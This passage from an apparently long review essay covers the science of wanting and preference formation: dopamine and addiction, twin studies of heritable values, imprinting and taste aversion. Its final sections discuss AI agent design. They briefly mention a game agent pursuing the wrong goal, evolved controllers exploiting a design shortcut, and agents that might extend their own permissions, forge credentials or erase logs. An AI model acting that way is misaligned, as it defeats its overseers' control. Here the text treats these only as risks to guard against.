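More recently, Nguyen and Berridge (2025), in *Wanting what hurts*, made rats seek out a metal rod that gave electric shocks. They used laser light to activate cells in the central amygdala whenever a rat came within 2 centimetres of the rod. Control rats soon learned to avoid it, and averaged 1.75 shocks a day over three days. Rats in which the laser activated cells with one type of dopamine receptor averaged about 14, and in a later test they repeatedly climbed over a barrier to reach the rod. Activating two other types of cell did not have this effect.

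On the fourth day the researchers left the laser off, and these rats took only 2.1 shocks on average, not reliably more than the controls took. With the laser on again the next day, they took 11.5. Their attraction to the rod evidently depended mostly on their brain state at the time.

Some of the rats made no effort to turn on the laser when no rod was present, yet they took nearly as many shocks as the others. This suggests that the rats weren't putting up with the shocks because the laser was itself rewarding. But only four rats in this comparison ignored the laser, so it could easily have missed a modest effect of reward.

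In earlier experiments of the same kind, rats could choose between sugar and cocaine. They intensely pursued whichever one had been paired with laser stimulation and ignored the other. As in Valenstein's experiments, stimulation produced much of the motivation, while experience influenced what the rats pursued.

### Drugs that raise "wanting" without "liking"

In 1993 Terry Robinson and Berridge proposed that addiction is a lasting change of this sort. According to their incentive-sensitisation theory, repeated binges on a drug make a vulnerable person's dopamine system react more strongly to the drug and its cues, an effect that can last for years. The cues then produce more "wanting", whether or not the person enjoys the drug more. In the formula, κ rises and stays high. Once κ doubles, a cue with a learned value of 1.3 has a pull of 2.6, even if the person expects no more pleasure than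 before.

Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment that separates "wanting" from ordinary prediction. Rats learned that one cue led to a second cue and then to sugar. The first cue was the most informative because it predicted everything that followed, but the second came closer to the sugar and made the rats check the food dish more. Some rats then received repeated large doses of amphetamine and had a month to recover. In these rats, and in rats that had just received amphetamine, cells in the ventral pallidum shifted towards responding most to the second cue. The theory predicts this shift if the drug strengthens "wanting" rather than the prediction of sugar or the pleasure of tasting it.

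Evidence from people supports the same conclusion, but less directly. In a ten-year study of drinkers, those who developed alcohol use disorder reported wanting alcohol more and more, while their liking for it stayed high and stable. In another study, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They pressed the cocaine button more, even though they said both were worthless.

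Medication for Parkinson's disease gives better evidence that dopamine is a cause of changes in wanting. Untreated patients are less likely than other people to develop addictions. But Terry Robinson and Berridge report that up to 45 percent of patients who take drugs that directly stimulate dopamine receptors may develop strong new urges, which can lead to compulsive gambling, shopping or eating. These patients cannot have learned from the medication that gambling pays. It remains unclear why the same drugs affect some patients and not others, and why one patient gambles and another shops.

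Critics object that people with addictions take drugs mainly to escape withdrawal and distress. Terry Robinson and Berridge accept that many do, but point out that people often relapse months after withdrawal has ended. The set-point model of cocaine does not easily explain these late relapses either, because its set point falls back when the rat is away from the drug. The model may explain why intake rises during heavy use, while sensitisation explains why the risk of relapse lasts.

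Opioids are harder to fit into the theory. *Opposite environmental gating of the experienced utility ('liking') and decision utility ('wanting') of heroin versus cocaine* reports that rats and people respond to heroin and cocaine in opposite ways depending on the setting, and argues that a theory that attributes the rewards of all drugs to dopamine alone cannot explain this. Terry Robinson and Berridge reply that opioids raise dopamine indirectly, by suppressing cells that normally inhibit dopamine neurons. *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?* (2026) also counts changes in another chemical messenger, glutamate, as part of sensitisation, which makes opioids easier to include but also makes the theory harder to refute.

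Dopamine's role in natural appetites is also in doubt. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* found that blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens did not reduce rats' appetite for salt. That experiment did not test whether a cue attracted the rats, so it does not contradict the salt-lever result, but it suggests that a need can make animals seek salt through another mechanism. Rolls argues more generally that wanting normally matches how rewarding something is, and that the two diverge mostly when drugs, disease or experimenters interfere with dopamine. If he is right, sensitisation could still explain addiction but would reveal less about how healthy people come to want things.

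Some recent work tries to extend the theory. *Frustration brake failure hypothesis of substance use disorders* calls it "useful, but incomplete" because it explains why motivation rises but not why the processes that should restrain it fail. *Alcohol Cues Invigorate Aversion-Resistant Alcohol Drinking* reports that cues for alcohol increased drinking even after the experimenters made the alcohol bitter with quinine, and interprets this as "wanting" despite reduced "liking". However, quinine spoils only the taste, so the animals may still have liked the alcohol's later effects.

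Sensitisation is a lasting effect of experience, but it differs from the learning in the Rescorla–Wagner formula because the person need not discover anything new about the drug. Ordinary learning still affects when the sensitised "wanting" appears. Terry Robinson and Berridge give the example of flight attendants who smoke. They typically feel no craving for most of a long flight, when they know they cannot smoke, and begin to crave a cigarette as the plane nears its destination.

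## How much must be built in before preferences can be learned

The rats that suddenly needed salt could seek it because their brains already connected its taste with a lack of sodium. All the theories assume some built-in starting point like this. Even the active-inference agents that learned preferences by counting started with curiosity and a set of categories to count. The theories differ on how much the starting point determines. If evolution supplied only a few crude signals, most of what an adult wants comes from her own history, but if it supplied hundreds of specialised motives, less of it depends on experience.

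### Can genes refer to an idea?

Turner (2022) argues in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* that genes cannot directly make anyone afraid of death. A child has to learn what death is, and the brain cells that come to represent it probably differ between people. To create the fear directly, genes would have to build a circuit that responds only when someone thinks about death, but the genome does not determine which cells that circuit should connect to. Engineers who want an AI to value trees have the same problem, because they cannot tell before training which parts of the network will represent a tree.

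The senses are wired much the same way in everyone, so Turner accepts that genes could build a simple detector for cute faces, connect it to the cells that carry signals from the eye, and have it trigger reward. He doubts that genes could do the same for thoughts about a partner's infidelity or somebody's status. He concludes that genes supply fairly simple rewards and learning machinery, from which values form in the way shard theory describes.

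The argument would fail if each idea settled in roughly the same place in every brain. Turner replies that people blind from birth have very differently organised brains but still care about other people, so a circuit tied to the usual location can't explain why people care. He first guessed that the chance that genes reach several such ideas was under 4 percent, then raised it to 8 and later lowered it to 3.

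Several readers of the essay objected that genes don't need to locate the idea, because learning can connect it to circuits that genes have already built. For example, an armed stranger makes the heart race, the brain learns to predict this response, and soon the thought of such a person is frightening. This seems plausible, and rats learn to fear a tone in the same way. But fear of the stranger would then be learned, which is close to Turner's own view.

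### Heritable values

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller objected that genes never have to locate anything in the adult brain. Evolution keeps the gene variants that build a better spine or retina, and it could do the same for motives. Jumping spiders, for example, have extra eyes that detect predators behind them, which in effect gives them a built-in way to avoid death.

Miller is right about evolution, but Turner's argument is about development. Natural selection can favour animals that avoid dying without giving them any idea of death. The spider's extra eyes respond to movement, which is the sort of thing Turner thinks genes can specify.

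Miller's other objection is that values are heritable. Heritability is the share of the differences in a trait, within a particular population, that goes with genetic differences. Twin studies estimate it by comparing identical twins with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary between people. *Justice sensitivity is undergirded by separate heritable motivations* describes the usual division into genes, surroundings that make twins alike, and everything that makes identical twins differ, including errors of measurement. In the simplest version, with r for the correlation between twins,

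genes = 2 × (r identical − r fraternal)

shared surroundings = 2 × r fraternal − r identical

everything else = 1 − r identical.

*Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation* (Kandler, Instinske and Bell, 2025) gives correlations, corrected for measurement error, from an earlier German study. Authoritarianism here means valuing obedience and convention, and social dominance means favouring a hierarchy of groups. The last three columns show the results of the simple formulas.

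| Attitude | r identical | r fraternal | Genes | Shared surroundings | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authoritarianism | 0.88 | 0.60 | 56% | 32% | 12% |
| Social dominance | 0.66 | 0.62 | 8% | 58% | 34% |

The simple formulas behind these percentages assume that people don't choose partners who think like them, but the twins' parents had similar attitudes, with correlations of 0.45 and 0.42. This makes fraternal twins more alike genetically, so the formulas underestimate the influence of genes. Kandler and colleagues' own study allowed for this by including parents and other siblings from 1,440 families. It found that genes accounted for similar shares of both attitudes, rather than 56 percent of one and 8 percent of the other. The samples and questions also differed, but heritability estimates clearly depend a good deal on the model used.

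Still, most studies of values find genetic influence. *Beyond culture and the family* (2020) reviewed all the published twin studies and reported significant heritabilities of 24.5 to 85.7 percent. The range omits estimates that were not significant, so it probably overstates the influence of genes. *Genes, Culture and Conservatism* cites a heritability of 56 percent for conservatism among twins who grew up apart, which is harder to attribute to a shared home.

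Parents may also have less influence than one would expect. *Genetic and Environmental Parent–Child Transmission of Value Orientations* (Kandler, Gottschling and Spinath, 2016) studied 399 pairs of twins aged 7 to 11 and their parents. Participants rated how much they resembled people who valued things like safety, power or excitement. Children resembled their parents mainly because they shared genes, but the largest source of differences between children was whatever family members did not share.

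### Why heritable values can still be learned

Miller took such findings as evidence against shard theory, which he considered close to a blank-slate theory. Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain with AI safety in mind, thinks the findings are compatible with shard theory. In *Heritability, behaviorism, and within-lifetime RL*, he proposes that people inherit different reward functions and learn, over many years, the ways of living that suit them.

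Suppose a gene variant makes singing in a group slightly more pleasant. People with the variant join more choirs, some of the choirs are in churches, and some of the singers become religious. Identical twins share the variant, so religious values would appear partly heritable in a twin study, even though no gene codes for religion. Genes can also influence what people learn to want or fear without involving the brain's rewards. A reader of Byrnes's essay pointed out that someone who inherits a small, weak body has more reason to learn to fear aggressive people.

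Byrnes also explains that parents have so little lasting effect because they control only part of what their child finds rewarding. In his illustration, a child enjoys her own defiant thoughts 3,000 times a day, while her parents praise her a few times, often for the wrong thing. Later she leaves home and tries other ways of living. Byrnes admits he doesn't know what innate reward could make defiance enjoyable. This is a real gap, because if the reward had to respond to defiance as such, genes would need access to abstract ideas, which Turner says they lack.

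Changes in heritability with age should help show how much is built in, but the evidence so far is inconclusive. Miller points out that the heritability of many traits rises as children grow up, which he thinks is the opposite of what shard theory predicts. Byrnes expects a rise, because people take time to find a way of life that suits their innate rewards. One study of conservatism found signs of genetic influence only after age 20. Kandler, Instinske and Bell expected a similar increase between ages 15 and 27 but found no significant change in the genetic share of either of the two attitudes they studied.

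Heritability is also a poor measure of how much is built in. Gamma and Liebrenz, in *Rethinking heritability*, distinguish the statistical meaning from the everyday one, in which a trait is heritable if parents pass it on. Practically everyone inherits the capacity for thirst, but if everyone had it to exactly the same degree, its statistical heritability would be zero because there would be no differences to explain. Family resemblance can also make learned values look built in. *Twin heritability models can tell you whatever you want to hear* shows that values passed on by upbringing can produce the same pattern as genes, and that researchers also need data on separated families to tell the two apart.

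The twin studies are strong evidence against the idea that upbringing alone determines values, but not against the idea that people learn them. A better test would follow the same gene variants in different societies. If a variant acts through a crude reward such as the pleasure of group singing, it should make people more religious where they sing in church and keener on football where they sing at matches. If it makes people more religious in both societies, whatever their customs, the built-in part is probably more specific than Byrnes and Turner think.

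### Templates that experience completes

Animal experiments can separate what is built in from what is learned much more cleanly, because experimenters can change an animal's first experiences. Newly hatched chicks and goslings follow the first suitable moving thing they see, which is normally their mother, but Konrad Lorenz got goslings to follow him. This learning, called filial imprinting, requires no food. Patrick Bateson and Ellen Reese found that day-old chicks and ducklings would also learn to step on a pedal that turned on a flashing light. Rats will work for a light that has previously signaled sugar, but these birds needed no such pairing.

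Chicks start out more ready to follow some things than others. In the 1980s Mark Johnson, Johan Bolhuis and Gabriel Horn kept chicks in the dark after hatching and then showed them either a rotating red box or a stuffed hen. The chicks' preferences shifted towards the object they had seen. But chicks tested a day later favoured the hen more than chicks tested two hours later, even when they had seen only the box. Horn and Brian McCabe found that damage to one part of the forebrain greatly weakened the preference for a familiar box but had much less effect on the preference for a hen.

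The built-in preference is fairly crude. Giorgio Vallortigara and colleagues showed newly hatched chicks moving dots that traced the joints of a walking animal. The chicks approached these more than dots that moved in other ways, but they were as willing to approach a walking cat as a walking hen. This rarely matters in nature, because the animal nearest to a hatching chick is nearly always its mother, so the chick can reliably learn the details from experience.

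Imprinting is probably the best animal example of a preference that comes from mere exposure, as in active inference. But a chick imprints only early in life, and much more readily on some objects than others. If exposure to everything counted equally, the chick would come to prefer the ground, because it sees the ground so often.

The term "built in" needs care, because a behaviour can be present at hatching and still depend on what happened before. Turner lowered his last estimate partly because of the psychologist Daniel Lehrman, who objected in the 1950s to calling a chick's pecking innate. Zing-Yang Kuo had earlier traced pecking to movements the chick makes inside the egg.

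Sexual preferences can also depend on early experience. In an experiment published in 1998, Keith Kendrick and colleagues gave newborn lambs to goats and newborn kids to sheep, and raised them in flocks that contained both species. As adults, the males strongly preferred the company of females of their foster mother's species, and preferred to mate with them. Three years of living only with their own species did not change this. The effect was weaker in females, whose preferences reversed within a year or two.

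This is strong evidence that sheep do not inherit a fixed preference for sheep. They apparently inherit a tendency to become attracted to animals like the one that raised them. The difference between males and females suggests that evolution also influences how easily later experience can change that attraction. A simple theory of reward learning would have trouble explaining the males' behavior, since three years should have been enough to correct an outdated estimate.

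Pair bonds in voles depend on a more specialised mechanism. Prairie voles usually form lasting pairs, but meadow voles usually don't. In the standard test, a vole is free for three hours to sit with its partner, with a stranger or alone. A prairie vole that has lived and mated with its partner for a day typically spends most of its social time with that partner. Genes cannot specify which individual will become the partner, so the vole must learn this.

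In 2004 Miranda Lim and colleagues used a virus to add receptors for the hormone vasopressin to the ventral forebrain of male meadow voles. The males then formed much stronger preferences for their partners. Adding one type of receptor can therefore let an animal become attached to a mate through ordinary experience. But no single receptor fully explains bonding. In 2023 Kristen Berendzen and colleagues reported that prairie voles without working receptors for oxytocin, another hormone long linked to bonding, still formed pairs.

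Built-in constraints also affect which associations an animal learns. In 1966 John Garcia and Robert Koelling gave thirsty rats flavoured water from a spout that set off a flash and a click at every lick. X-rays or lithium chloride later made some of the rats sick, while others received electric shocks. Garcia and Koelling then tested the rats with the taste alone and with the flash and click alone.

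| What happened after drinking | Flavoured water, no flash or click | Plain water with flash and click |
|---|---|---|
| Sickness | Rats avoided it | Rats drank it |
| Shock | Rats drank it | Rats avoided it |

All the rats had experienced both kinds of cue. If taste were simply easier to notice, they would have avoided it after shock too. A general learning rule, such as the Rescorla–Wagner formula with one learning rate per cue, cannot produce this pattern. To produce it, the formula needs a separate learning rate for each pairing of a cue with a consequence.

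Garvin Gemberling and Michael Domjan found in 1982 that rats only a day old connected sickness with taste, and shock with the texture of the floor. The pups had had very little time to learn from ordinary life that food causes sickness and that lights and noises do not, so the similar bias in older rats may not depend on such learning.

The bias differs between species in a way that suits how they find food. Hardy Wilcoxon and colleagues gave rats and quail water that was both blue and sour, then made them sick. The rats later avoided sour water but not blue water. The quail avoided both, and the colour affected them more than the taste did. Quail find food largely by sight, so colour is a useful warning for them.

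### The "Artificial Id" experiment

Researchers should be able to list everything an artificial agent starts with. Shkolnikov (2026) reported in *Artificial Id* that a useful drive can arise in a program that receives no task or reward. Shkolnikov hopes that such a drive, the "id", could one day determine what a language model, the "ego", pursues and when it stops.

The experiment was much simpler. A simulated body moved around a dish with two sources, one of which contained food. Its controller used 20 numbers to convert sensor readings into movement. Each controller controlled the body until an internal clock expired, and the clock ticked 20 times more slowly near food. A mutated copy of a randomly chosen surviving controller then took over the same body. Each condition had 2,048 parallel lineages, ran for 100 controller lifetimes and used three random seeds.

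The controllers could not read the clock, and nobody told them to look for food. But if a controller spends a fraction f of its time near food, its life is longer by a factor of

1 / (1 − 0.95f).

A controller lives 1.6 times as long if it spends 40 percent of its time near food, and 4.2 times as long if it spends 80 percent. Controllers that live longer can be copied for longer, so those that stay near food become more common. Shkolnikov acknowledges that this is a fitness criterion. The task is built into the rule that decides which controllers survive rather than into the controller itself, as it was in Ackley and Littman's evolved populations.

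The designer also supplied sensors for the direction and strength of each source, and a separate command that pushed the body roughly towards the food. In the first version of the dish, this guidance worked so well that selection favoured controllers that pushed backwards all the time, which kept the body just inside the feeding area without using the sensors. Shkolnikov then made the guidance out of date, so a constant push was no longer enough.

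The table gives the share of time near food over the last 20 lifetimes, with one figure for each seed where there are three.

| Situation | Controllers that kept adapting | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-date guidance | 68%, 74%, 86% | 40.5% for the best constant push, 67% for a hand-built controller |
| Food sensor's left and right reversed halfway through | Above 40.5% in all three | Below 1% for populations that stopped adapting |
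| Food moved to the other source halfway through | 80%, 54%, 72% | 43%, 17%, 20% for populations that stopped adapting |

The controllers in the first row had started at about 3 percent, and removing their food sensor sharply reduced their performance. Controls in which food did not affect survival stayed below the constant push. This is good evidence that, without a reward signal, selection can produce sensible behaviour and replace it when the world changes. Three seeds are too few to say how reliably this happens. The method of mutation also mattered. With a fixed mutation size, the results after the reversal were 44, 53 and 5 percent.

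The behaviour that arose looks more like a habit than a drive. A rat behaves differently as it gets hungrier, but these controllers could not detect that their time was running out. Populations that had stopped adapting also did much worse when the food moved. A better test would let controllers sense how much time they had left. If they then searched harder for food as time ran out and explored when they had nearly all of it left, they would have something much more like hunger.

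The experiment did not test whether an individual controller can learn during its life, or whether the method works when survival depends on something other than location. It also did not connect the controller to a language model. The larger proposal may still work, but a body staying near food in a dish is very weak evidence either way.

### What a designer gives up

Pepper, the method for learning preferences by counting, has no reward function that a designer could use to control the agent. Sajid and colleagues say that where control matters, the agent would first need to learn precise preferences under supervision.

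Supervision of this kind could work, but how long its effect lasts depends on how fast the agent learns afterward. Suppose a safe outcome and an unsafe outcome each start with a count of 1. After 999 supervised observations of the safe outcome, the agent prefers it by ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. If the agent keeps learning at the same rate, 999 observations of the unsafe outcome will erase the preference. If the designer cuts the learning rate to a hundredth after supervision, erasing it will take 99,900 observations. Stopping learning would protect the preference completely, but the agent could no longer adapt.

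This makes the designer a little like the parents Byrnes describes, who can arrange a child's surroundings but cannot decide what she will find rewarding in them. The designer has the advantage of controlling everything the agent sees during supervision, but that advantage shrinks once the agent is in use and its choices determine what it sees next.

Keeping the reward function does not guarantee control either. The video-game agent ran past the coin even though its designers had chosen its reward function, but they could at least have moved the coin and trained it again. Pepper has no reward to correct, so a designer who dislikes one of its preferences has to change its experiences or edit its counts.

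Shkolnikov would let the drive adapt and place limits outside it, so that the agent could not extend its own permissions, create credentials or erase the record of its actions. These are sensible precautions for any agent that keeps learning, though the experiment did not test them. They restrict what the agent can do without changing what it wants, so an agent with a bad preference would keep looking for permitted ways to satisfy it.
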